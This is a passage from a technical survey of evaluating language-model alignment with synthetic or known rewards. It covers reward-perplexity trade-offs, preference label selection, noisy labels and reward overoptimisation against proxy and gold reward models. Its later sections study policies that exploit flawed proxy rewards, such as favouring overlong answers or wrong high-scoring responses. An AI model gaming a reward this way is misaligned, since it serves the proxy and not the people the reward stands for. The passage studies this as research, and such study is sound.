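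Human raters agreed with the classifier that these texts were positive. Removing the penalty raised sentiment by 0.78 points but lowered coherence by 0.30 points, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.035). Raters often disagreed with one another about individual texts. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was at most 0.21 for coherence. The averages are more reliable than any single rating, but which policy is better still depends on the purpose of the text.

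The weighted sum gives no clear answer either. PPO without the penalty ranks first for any lambda below about 1.1. In the example with models A, B and C, a lambda of 0.5 was large enough to select the most cautious model, but here it would select PPO without the penalty, which repeats its praise.

The paper's label for the metric, "Perplexity (GPT-2)", is also ambiguous. It could mean GPT-2's perplexity on the outputs or the fine-tuned GPT-2's perplexity on human reviews. The benchmark's code library, AllenAI's *RL4LMs*, passes the generated texts, the human texts and the current model to every metric, so it allows both calculations.

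The second reading fits the results better. An unchanged GPT-2 should easily predict repeated stock praise, yet perplexity rose by 24% when the penalty was removed. If this reading is right, GRUE's perplexity measures how well a policy still predicts human-written text rather than the plausibility of its own reviews.

Another GRUE result shows that you can't tell what went wrong from perplexity alone. Most of the PPO runs discounted the final reward, so early tokens received less credit for it than late ones. With no discounting, PPO reached a perplexity of 41.0, almost as high as without the KL penalty. But its classifier score was only 0.651, and its distinct-2 was 0.295, about the same as for the original GPT-2. The policy trained without the KL penalty had lost much of its variety.

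Ramamurthy and colleagues also used the benchmark to promote their own algorithm, NLPO, a version of PPO that rules out unlikely tokens during training. On this task, its advantage over PPO at the same KL target was small. NLPO scored 0.611 and PPO scored 0.602, both at a perplexity of 33.8, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.023 and 0.012. Human raters found no significant difference between the two.

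### Higher reward at lower perplexity

The choice of lambda doesn't matter if one model is better on both measurements. Dong and colleagues reported such a result for RAFT, which fine-tunes a model in rounds. In each round, the model generates K responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picks the best response to each prompt, and the model trains on those.

The experiment used LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, first fine-tuned on the preferred responses in a public dataset of conversations with human preference labels. A separate 3-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the dataset's comparisons, picked the preferred response in about 75% of validation pairs. This reward is not synthetic, because the labels came from people.

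| Model | Reward | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 0.772 | 3.781 | 0.250 |
| PPO, beta 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 | 0.262 |
| RAFT, K = 32, temperature 1 | 2.294 | 4.031 | 0.258 |
| RAFT, K = 32, temperature 0.85 | 2.329 | 3.953 | 0.245 |

The third row is the paper's main result. RAFT beats PPO on both reward and perplexity, so it ranks higher at any positive lambda. The last row does even better on both, but its responses are less varied, which a plot of reward against perplexity wouldn't show.

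Here the perplexity is the trained model's perplexity on 6,000 held-out responses that people had preferred. The starting model has the lowest value, as expected, because it had just trained on responses of the same kind. A small rise from that value shows that a model retains most of what it learned in that training, but not that its own responses are fluent.

This perplexity also does not follow the KL divergence. In a separate test with K = 8, Dong and colleagues added a KL penalty to RAFT's ranking of responses. Stronger penalties kept the model closer to the starting model and lowered its reward from 2.143 to 2.029. Perplexity was 3.921 with no penalty and 3.953 at all three penalty strengths.

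The paper also plots reward against perplexity during training, keeping the highest reward wherever several models had the same perplexity. RAFT balanced the two better than PPO only when the reward exceeded about 1.85. RAFT's first rounds change the model considerably, and Dong and colleagues concede that PPO may be preferable when only a slight change is wanted.

Seven human judges compared responses to 100 prompts from RAFT and the PPO model in the table, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred RAFT 66 times and PPO 14 times, with 20 ties. Against a PPO model with a weaker KL penalty, they preferred RAFT 44 times and PPO 32 times. The judgements support the ranking, but they don't isolate its cause. RAFT updated all of the model's weights, while PPO trained only a small set of added ones because of memory limits. RAFT's responses were also about 22% longer on average.

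### Adding diversity and coherence

Perplexity on held-out text can't measure the effect of a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged, because the perplexity stays the same. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) tested such a method, AdaSearch, and had to score the outputs instead. AdaSearch generates a response block by block, sampling several candidates for each block and keeping the one with the highest reward. The main version, Decay, samples more candidates for the early blocks, on the theory that the opening largely determines the rest.

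For positive movie reviews, the reward came from a small classifier trained on Rotten Tomatoes reviews. The paper reports the perplexity of the outputs under "a separate language model", along with distinct-2 as a measure of diversity. It also measures coherence by turning each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaging the cosine similarity between neighbouring sentences. These are the results for DeepSeek-7B:

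| Method | Reward | Perplexity | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.44 | 16.59 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Best-of-N | 0.97 | 12.13 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| AdaSearch, Decay | 0.99 | 12.03 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| AdaSearch, equal effort on every block | 0.99 | 11.81 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

Selecting for positive sentiment raised the reward and lowered perplexity, so there was no trade-off to balance in a combined score. Stock phrases of praise may explain the lower perplexity. Equal effort on every block beats Decay by a tiny margin when the two are compared only on reward and perplexity.

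Rewards were so close to the maximum that they barely separated the methods. Best-of-N and Decay differed by only 0.02 in reward, but when GPT-4.1 judged the outputs, Decay beat ordinary sampling 89% of the time, compared with 78% for best-of-N.

The extra measurements are more revealing on the paper's harmlessness task, where the model answers harmful questions. Compared with best-of-N, Decay reduced perplexity from 34.80 to 10.65, which Quamar and colleagues take as evidence that alignment improved without loss of fluency. But diversity fell from 0.77 to 0.70, and coherence fell from 0.41 to 0.32, below the 0.35 of ordinary sampling. The reward rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. A weighted sum of reward and log perplexity would show a large improvement, mostly because the text became easier to predict.

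A response that repeats one sentence gets the highest possible coherence score, because its neighbouring sentences have a cosine similarity of 1, and it will usually have a low perplexity too. Of the four measurements, only diversity is sure to get worse.

### What a sound report contains

A reader needs to know which text the perplexity refers to, which exact version of which model scored it, and what calculation settings were used. The documentation for Hugging Face's widely used language model library shows the effect of one setting when GPT-2 scores a long text that must be split into pieces. Perplexity is 19.44 if the pieces don't overlap and 16.44 if each one overlaps half of the previous one, which gives the model more context. At a lambda of 0.5, a difference of that size would shift a combined score by 0.08, several times the gap between models B and C.

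Researchers should report reward and perplexity separately, for several settings of each method and several training seeds, and state the form of the reward. If they also rank models by a combined score, they should give the range of lambda over which each model wins. "B wins between 0.11 and 0.46" is much more informative than "B wins at 0.2". A perplexity limit or a lambda is more convincing if the researchers fixed it before they saw the results, for example by setting the limit from the perplexity of human reviews under the same scoring model.

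Researchers should report KL divergence whenever the policy's probabilities are available, because it includes the entropy that output perplexity leaves out. For methods such as AdaSearch, whose output probabilities are hard to calculate, they can sample several responses to each prompt and measure how much they differ. They should also print some responses chosen at random. Anyone who reads the Bergman continuation will see that "I highly recommend these movies!" appears three times, which they could not infer from a perplexity of 41.9.

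## What a known reward makes measurable

Reward, KL divergence and perplexity measure the finished policy. A known reward also lets researchers study the preference data used to train it. They can label as many pairs as they want, relabel the same pairs with a deliberate fault, count every wrong label, and repeat a run with new random seeds, all for little more than the cost of computing. With human labels, most of these experiments would be too expensive, and some would be impossible because nobody knows which labels are wrong.

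### How many labels a method needs

Ziegler and colleagues asked how many labeller queries it takes to optimise a reward almost as well as an algorithm with direct access to that reward. They kept the task, the 124-million-parameter model and the KL target of 8 nats fixed, and varied only the source of PPO's reward. PPO optimised either the classifier's log odds for every continuation it generated or the scores of a proxy trained on a limited number of simulated choices among four continuations. They ran five seeds.

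PPO did nearly as well with 20,000 to 60,000 queries as with direct access to the classifier's scores. Direct access uses one score for each of the 2 million continuations in a run, so the queries amount to 1% to 3% of that number. Early in training, the proxy sometimes even sped up learning.

Both kinds of run use the same optimiser, so any gap between them comes from the proxy and its labels. An experimenter can extend the series by putting the estimated optimum above them and a run with faulty labels below. Suppose the results at 8 nats were these:

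| Policy | Reward | Loss from the row above | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible policy | 5.0 | n/a | n/a |
| PPO on the classifier's score | 4.4 | 0.6 | The optimiser |
| PPO on a proxy trained on correct labels | 4.2 | 0.2 | Too few labels, or a poor proxy |
| The same, with 30% of labels flipped | 3.5 | 0.7 | Wrong labels |

The split is approximate, because an optimiser may behave differently on a proxy's scores than on the classifier's. But with human labels, an experimenter could do only the last two kinds of run, wouldn't know what share of the labels were wrong in either, and couldn't measure the reward.

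The human-label experiments in the same paper were much harder to interpret. On positive sentiment, models trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 human choices performed about equally well, and only those trained on fewer did worse. But Ziegler and colleagues left error bars off these results because they had no estimate of how much training runs vary. When a model trained on 2,500 choices to write descriptive prose did badly, they attributed it to chance in the reinforcement learning; with a simulated labeller, they could easily have repeated the run.

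The human experiments used a larger model and a different KL target from the mock experiment. They also measured how often people preferred one model's text to another's, while the mock experiment compared exact scores. Small differences in reward are hard to see in such win rates, so the smaller human figure doesn't mean that people teach a model more efficiently than a classifier does.

The figure of 20,000 to 60,000 also assumes a labeller that never contradicts itself. The hired labellers were far less consistent, so a budget based on a simulated labeller is probably too low for people answering the same kind of question.

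### Which comparisons to label

Some comparisons teach a reward model more than others, so a good choice of pairs can save labels. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, tested a method called APO, which always labels the pairs about which the reward model is least certain. It represents each response by a list of numbers from the language model's internal layers, and a pair by the difference z between its two lists. The uncertainty of a pair is

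sqrt( zᵀ V⁻¹ z ), where V = lambda × identity + the sum of z zᵀ over the pairs already labelled

Suppose lambda is 1. A pair whose difference has length 1 and points in a new direction has an uncertainty of 1. After three labels on pairs with that same difference, V equals 4 in that direction and the uncertainty is 0.5. The next label therefore goes to a pair whose difference points in another direction. The formula depends on which pairs have labels but not on which response won, so an experimenter could pick all the pairs before anyone labels them, as long as the representations stay fixed.

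Das and colleagues tested APO, a method for choosing which pairs to label, on movie reviews. They used GPT-2 as the language model and a pool of 5,000 pairs whose winners were picked by a sentiment classifier. They varied the number of labeled pairs and chose them either with APO or at random. A reward model trained on 250 APO pairs predicted held-out preferences better than one trained on 2,000 random pairs. They then ran PPO with a reward model trained on 500 APO pairs and with one trained on 2,000 random pairs. The APO policy won 60% of comparisons against the other policy, as judged by the classifier's score.

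Das and colleagues repeated the test on a public dataset of conversations, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the known reward. This let them sort pairs by the difference between the two responses' rewards, which is impossible with plain human choices. The rewards differed by at most 1 in 4,500 of the 8,000 training pairs, and by more than 3 in only 1,000. APO again won 60% of comparisons. But they built this mix to make careful selection matter, so the gain on an ordinary pool could be smaller.

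Das and colleagues' theoretical case against random selection also depends on how they measure failure. Suppose 999 of 1,000 prompts give the reward model the same information, and one depends on information the others don't provide. A researcher who labels 50 prompts at random misses the odd one about 95% of the time, and the learned policy can then get it wrong. Das and colleagues judge a policy by its shortfall on its worst prompt, so this counts as a complete failure, even though the average reward over all 1,000 prompts would hardly change.

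*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, from June 2026, aims instead at the standard objective, which averages over prompts. It proves that with n labels DPO's shortfall is at most a constant times

(1/n) × trace( I × Σ⁻¹ )

and gives a lower bound of the same form. The matrix Σ describes how much the chosen pairs differ in each direction, and I describes how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to an error in each direction. Suppose there are two directions, and errors in the second matter nine times as much. If a share w of the labels goes to the first, the trace is 1/w + 9/(1 − w). An even split gives 20. The best split puts a quarter of the labels on the first direction and gives 16, so it reaches the same bound with 20% fewer labels. Ignoring either direction makes the trace infinite.

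Both matrices depend on the best policy, which nobody knows before collecting labels, so the method uses the reference model instead. The proof covers this substitution if the reference model is close to the best policy. In simulations with invented linear rewards, using the reference model worked almost as well as using the true values. Comparing the responses that the reference model produces most often worked badly, because likely responses are not necessarily informative.

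The movie-review experiment in the same paper follows Rafailov and colleagues' recipe but allows only 175 labelled pairs. It covers two decisions:

| Decision | Available pairs | Chosen by the method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which prompts to label | 1,000 prompts with one pair each | 175 prompts | The first 175 prompts |
| Which responses to compare | 175 prompts with 28 pairs each | One pair per prompt | The first two responses to each prompt |

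Everything else stayed the same, including the DPO settings and the seven values of beta. In both tasks, the selected pairs gave a better reward-KL frontier than the baseline. The researchers repeated the prompt experiment 30 times and the response experiment 80 times, each time with new candidate prompts, new responses and newly trained policies.

The classifier saves the most money on that repetition. Testing two ways of choosing 175 pairs, 110 times each, takes about 38,500 labels. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human label, the labels alone would cost at least $38,500. Without the repetition, a lucky draw of 175 pairs could easily be mistaken for a better method.

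Neither study simulates the effort of answering. A classifier takes as long over a difficult pair as over an easy one, but people may be slower and less reliable on the unusual comparisons that these methods tend to select. Their errors could then cancel out the extra information a method gains from those comparisons.

### Wrong labels

Measuring the damage from wrong labels requires a dataset that starts with correct labels. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite estimates that at least a quarter of the labels in a widely used human preference dataset are wrong, so they used Anthropic's persona evaluations instead. Each statement in these evaluations either fits or doesn't fit a given trait, which makes it fairly clear which answer a model with that trait should prefer.

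They trained Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model, on two traits. They raised the share of wrong labels from 0 to 50% in steps of 5 percentage points and kept the statements, the model and the two passes over the data the same. They did this for DPO, IPO and SLiC, a loss that stops pushing a pair apart once its margin is large enough. For each setting, they measured how often the trained model preferred the right answer on held-out statements, averaged over ten runs.

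In one version of the experiment, every label had the same chance of being flipped, which requires only trustworthy labels. In the other, the labeller was unsure of close comparisons, so the experiment needed a reward to measure how close each comparison was. Im and Li therefore trained a linear classifier on the language model's internal representations of the statements and used its output as the true reward. They divided each difference in reward by a number omega before applying the sigmoid, and searched for the omega that produced each desired error rate to within 0.1 percentage points. For one trait, a desire to remove safety precautions, an omega of 4.84 gives 25% wrong labels and an omega of 29 gives 45%.

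The two faults can thus produce equally many wrong labels in different places. At an overall error rate of 25% for that trait, the chance of a wrong label is:

| Difference in reward | Random flips | Unsure labeller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 45% |
| 10 | 25% | 11% |
| 20 | 25% | 2% |

Under both faults, accuracy for a willingness to make acausal trades (deals between agents who can't communicate) held up until a large share of the labels was wrong, while accuracy for the desire to remove safety precautions declined sooner and more nearly in a straight line. Im and Li attribute this to the distance between the model's average representations of statements that fit the trait and statements that don't, which is 18.3 for acausal trades and 5.1 for safety precautions. The distance also depends on the model. An instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B had larger distances, and its accuracy held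 up better when labels were flipped. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B had smaller distances, and its accuracy held up worse.

More data helps offset wrong labels, but the amount needed rises quickly with the share that are wrong. If a share e of the labels is wrong, they cancel an equal number of correct ones, leaving a net share of 1 − 2e correct. With 30 wrong labels out of 100, the net is 40 correct labels. In Im and Li's analysis, the number of samples needed to stay accurate grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2e)², so a dataset with 40% wrong labels needs about 16 times as many samples as one with 10%. They checked the general pattern in a simulation with a linear model and two groups of samples, varying the number of samples and how tightly each group clusters around its average, and averaged 100 runs at each setting.

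This cancelling is also why randomly flipped labels do only mild harm. If 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong at random, about 80% of the labels on every kind of comparison are still right, and collecting more makes the right answer clearer. But if the labellers always pick the longer review, and the 200 wrong labels are the cases where the shorter one was better, then every label on those cases is wrong, and collecting more only reinforces the mistake.

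Im and Li discuss other kinds of error only briefly. If some samples are more likely to be mislabelled than others, they expect their result to hold with the average error rate, because their proof controls the number of wrong labels. But the average is 20% in both versions of the example, and the damage is quite different. They do expect a higher risk when the wrong labels are arranged in the worst possible way, which is closer to the case of the labellers who favour length.

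The linear reward also makes the task easier because it depends on features that the language model already has, so the model can represent it without learning anything new. People's preferences may depend on features the model lacks.

### Annotators who disagree

A label can go against the majority without being wrong, because people want different things. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, simulated three groups of annotators who compare continuations of movie reviews. One group prefers long, analytical continuations, another prefers short, direct ones, and the third prefers ones that mention both strengths and weaknesses. Each group has its own score for every continuation, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns these scores into the group's preferences. The scores measure style, but they serve as synthetic rewards just as sentiment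 scores do.

The training data use the average of the three groups' preferences, and that average may not match any single reward. Suppose one group ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. If each group always picks the response it ranks higher, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. No single reward can score A above B, B above C, and C above A.

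Ahmed and colleagues look for a policy that is hard for any rival policy to beat. Their robust version also allows for preferences to change after training. An imaginary opponent can alter the probability that one response beats another, provided the KL divergences of the altered probabilities from the originals sum to no more than a fixed limit. Lowering a 52% preference to 50% takes a divergence of 0.0008 nats, while lowering an 80% preference to 50% takes 0.22. With a limit of 0.01, the opponent can reduce twelve of the 52% majorities to 50% but none of the 80% ones, so the robust policy learns not to rely on narrow majorities.

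For the experiment, a language model wrote eight continuations for each of 8,000 review openings. The robust method and a version without the opponent, called NashMD, then chose how often to use each of the eight. No language model was fine-tuned, so this tests the choice among fixed texts, and both methods worked with the same texts and the same average preferences. Ahmed and colleagues then changed the preferences and counted how often the robust policy won at least half of its comparisons with NashMD:

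| Change in preferences | Training budget | Small change (0.05) | Medium change (0.20) | Large change (0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 98.6% | 92.7% | 84.4% |
| Random | 0.15 | 93.4% | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Different mix of groups | 0.01 | 97.4% | 89.7% | 81.8% |
| Different mix of groups | 0.15 | 91.7% | 84.0% | 77.5% |

Preparing for a small change in preferences helped even when the actual change was much larger, and preparing for a larger one did worse throughout. With human raters, testing each new mix of groups would require recruiting a new panel and asking it about the same continuations. With classifier scores, it only requires changing three weights, and the experiment sampled 600 changed sets of preferences at each size of change.

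The percentages are a poor measure of how much better the robust policy is. A changed set of preferences counts as a full success even if the robust policy wins only 50.1% of comparisons under it. An exact tie also counts, so two identical policies would score 100%.

The simulated groups are also much simpler than real ones. Every member of a group shares the same score, and the experimenters know how many groups there are and what each one wants. In a real dataset, researchers would have to infer this from the labels. The simulated groups also disagree about style, so a medium-length, fairly balanced review may satisfy everyone to some extent, but some disagreements between people allow no such compromise.

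### Acceptable responses and merely better ones

An ordinary preference label shows which response is better but not whether either is acceptable. To study this difference, Rho and Lee used a simulated labeller that could reject both responses. They trained a reward model on 10,000 of its choices, then used the model for best-of-N sampling with N from 1 to 32. Because the rescaled classifier score has a fixed threshold of 0 for acceptability, they could count false acceptances, in which the reward model rated an unacceptable review as acceptable.

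As N rose from 1 to 32, the average true reward increased, but so did false acceptances, from 104 to 210. Best-of-N favours responses that the reward model overrates. The problem is worst on prompts where the policy almost never writes an acceptable response. If the reward model wrongly accepts 1% of the responses to such a prompt, the chance that it accepts at least one of 32 is about 27%.

Their remedy is to raise the bar as N grows. They took 500 prompts, generated 150 responses to each, and used a statistical test to find the hard ones. With their settings, a prompt counts as hard only if the reward model approves at most one response out of 150. If F(t) is the share of all responses to hard prompts that score t or less, the new threshold for N responses is the value t that solves

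F(t)^N = F(0)

The approval threshold rose with N so that the best of N responses to a hard prompt was as likely to be approved as a single response at the old threshold. It was 0.26 for 4 responses, 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32.

The new method generates 16 responses and stops if the best one passes. Otherwise it generates 16 more and checks again against the higher threshold. Rho and Lee call this the guardrail. A faster version, the accelerator, works the same way but keeps the threshold at 0.

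| Method | False acceptances | Acceptable reviews turned down | Share of approved reviews that are acceptable | Share of acceptable reviews approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32 | 210 | 74 | 88.0% | 95.4% |
| Guardrail | 63 | 548 | 94.3% | 65.7% |
| Accelerator | 225 | 73 | 87.0% | 95.4% |

The guardrail cut false acceptances by 70%, partly because it approved far fewer reviews, 1,116 instead of 1,749. The share of unacceptable reviews among those it approved also fell, from 12% to just under 6%. But it rejected more than seven times as many acceptable reviews. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens after a rejection. A customer service system could pass the question to a person, which is one of the uses Rho and Lee suggest. The accelerator made slightly more mistakes than best-of-32 but took 6.2 seconds on average instead of 8.0.

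Human labels would make these counts much less certain. A person might accept a response today and reject it tomorrow, and Rho and Lee point out that a human dataset records only one choice, not the average judgement behind it. The classifier's score gives that average directly.

They argue that people's standards depend on the prompt, since a factual question calls for more precision than a creative one, and they designed the reward model to learn these differences. But their simulated labeller applies the same standard, a score of 0, to every prompt, so the experiment can't test whether the reward model would learn such differences.

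Rho and Lee also kept the labeller's random noise at one level, so the false acceptances could come from noisy labels or from the limits of a reward model with only 270 million parameters. Relabelling the same 10,000 pairs without the noise and retraining the reward model would help separate the two. This would take little compute, since they trained all their models on a single modest graphics card.

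## Large reward models as the known reward

A sentiment classifier scores one simple quality, and a learned proxy can imitate it closely. In Ziegler and colleagues' mock task, PPO did almost as well with a proxy as with the classifier's own scores. People who compare answers to general questions care about accuracy, relevance, tone and much else, so a proxy for their judgments can go wrong in many more ways.

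To study those failures, researchers replace the classifier with a large reward model trained on human preferences, which they call a gold reward model. They train smaller proxy reward models on pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then optimise responses against a proxy, using best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and score the results with the gold model.

### Why the gold model is larger

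Coste, Anwar and colleagues explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. A gold model much larger than its proxies recreates this difficulty, because the proxies are too small to copy it exactly.

The movie-review experiments don't use a gold model much larger than the proxy. In the DPO paper, the learned proxy was built on GPT-2-large, which has about twice as many parameters as the sentiment classifier. With enough labels, a proxy of that size might match the classifier almost perfectly. By contrast, a proxy with 3 million parameters is very unlikely to match a gold model with 6 billion, however many labels it gets.

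A gold model can also score answers to ordinary instructions, so the proxies can fail in ways that matter in real use. Gao and colleagues mention that in related experiments, optimised policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better. But a gold score is harder to interpret than a classifier's log odds, because nobody can list everything that goes into it.

### The KL divergence of best-of-N

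Best-of-N is popular in these experiments partly because its KL divergence depends only on N. To see why, give each response a percentile u, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that have a lower proxy score. A single random response is equally likely to have any percentile between 0 and 1. The best of N falls below u only if all N responses do, which has a probability of u^N, so its percentile has the density N × u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average log of that density:

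KL = log N + (N − 1) × average of log u = log N − (N − 1)/N

The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1/N for the best of N responses.

| N | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 8,192 | 8.0 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

At large N, each additional nat takes about 2.7 times as many draws. The formula does not depend on the proxy's quality, so a useless proxy moves the policy as far as a good one.

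Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a prompt has only two possible responses, both equally likely, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 nats for N = 1,000. The formula is nearly exact when N² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1, because the same text then rarely appears twice among the samples. This condition usually holds for long answers but not for one-word answers.

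### The rise and fall of gold reward

Gao and colleagues introduced the gold-model experiment in 2022. Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 labels from the gold model. The main policy had 1.2 billion parameters.

As they optimised a proxy harder, its score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12-million-parameter proxy choosing the answer:

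| N | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rambling text about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy had the right answer among its first ten candidates and later dropped it for a tornado. Single questions are erratic, and here even the gold model scores the pothole above the sponge. Averaged over many questions, the gold scores follow smooth curves. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy's reward set to 0, the curves are:

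best-of-N: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a sets how fast the reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b), with a reward of a²/(4b). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), with a reward of b × d.

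These invented constants give curves with roughly the right shapes:

| KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-N (a = 1, b = 0.2) | Reinforcement learning (a = 0.5, b = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 1.29 |
| 100 | Out of reach | 1.55 |
| 400 | Out of reach | 1.01 |

Here best-of-N peaks at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws, and reinforcement learning peaks at about 106 nats. Reaching even 25 nats with best-of-N would take about 200 billion draws per prompt.

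Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, which makes a good fit less impressive. But they chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it predicted the gold scores well in a later experiment up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has a known flaw: its slope is infinite at d = 0. Versions without this flaw either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

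Larger proxies overoptimised less, and b fell smoothly as their size increased. More labels also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no equally clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data made little difference. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, compared with 0.686 for one pass and 0.693 for guessing, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655.

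A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the smaller policy and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The more capable policy therefore did not exploit the proxy any faster.

### Two explanations for the curve

Both curves illustrate Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues separate two effects, one of which is noise in the proxy. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 4 above average on the proxy is then expected to score only 2 above average on the gold score, because selecting for a high proxy score favours high noise as much as real quality. Such noise slows the rise in gold reward but can't make it fall.

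The fall happens only if the proxy gets worse as the policy moves away from the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better among the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues attribute the b term mostly to this effect. They did not test the two explanations separately, so attributing the terms this way is an interpretation of the fitted constants.

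Their results also complicate comparisons by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve and to overoptimise, but the two methods looked much more alike when plotted against proxy score. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor measure of how hard different algorithms have optimised. A reward-KL frontier is still a fair comparison if drift is penalised, as in the standard objective, but two policies at 10 nats may have exploited their proxies to very different degrees.

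When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but not a higher gold score. The penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

### Retraining and ensembles

One remedy is to collect new labels during training and retrain the proxy on the policy's current outputs. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, and a and b stay the same, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that the final gold reward is higher by b × d × log k. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated rounds with simulated preferences. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from one round to the next, although with some ways of restarting the policy, it often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

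Coste and colleagues kept the labels fixed and trained several proxies instead. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus lambda times the variance, which penalizes disagreement.

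Suppose five proxies score two responses:

| | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 5.0 | 2.60 | 1.9 | 1.88 |
| Response B | 2.4, 2.5, 2.3, 2.4, 2.4 | 2.40 | 2.3 | 2.40 |

The mean picks A because one proxy overrates it. The other two rules pick B.

With best-of-N up to 12,500 draws, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single proxy. When a random 25% of the labels were wrong, the improvement was about 75%. Neither of the two cautious rules led to overoptimisation in either case, but the mean did when labels were wrong. With PPO, however, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. Preventing it with a single proxy and wrong labels took a penalty of 0.2, which restricted the policy enough to lower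 its final gold score considerably.

Disagreement between proxies reveals only the errors they don't share. If all five overrate long answers, their scores agree and every rule picks the long answer. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found such shared errors, which ensembles did not fix. Ensembles did better when their members differed in pretraining seed than when they differed only in fine-tuning, presumably because the members' errors were less alike.

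Ensembles also take several times the memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates uncertainty from the last layer of a single reward model. Its formula is similar to the one Das and colleagues used to choose pairs for labelling. In a test with known rewards, the estimate tracked the gap between proxy and true reward.

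### Overoptimisation without a proxy

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO is prone to overoptimisation even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of beta. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate against human-written summaries first rose and then fell. Runs with weak KL constraints often did best after only a quarter of one pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, and IPO was the least affected method.

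Their explanation is that preference pairs constrain the policy too little. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and two contradictory labels, one preferring the first response to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy changes both responses' probabilities by the same factor. A policy can meet this condition by splitting its probability evenly between the two, or by giving almost all of it to the third response, which no labeller has seen.

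Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-N formula, did about equally well, so neither formula fits clearly better. The win rates came from GPT-4 as judge, not a gold model, so this experiment shows a similar curve without a known reward.

### A plateau instead of a fall

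Gold reward does not always fall. In October 2026, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold reward and trained policies with between 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters on proxies of similar size. They expressed both rewards in standard deviations and calculated the share of the proxy's gain that the gold reward did not match:

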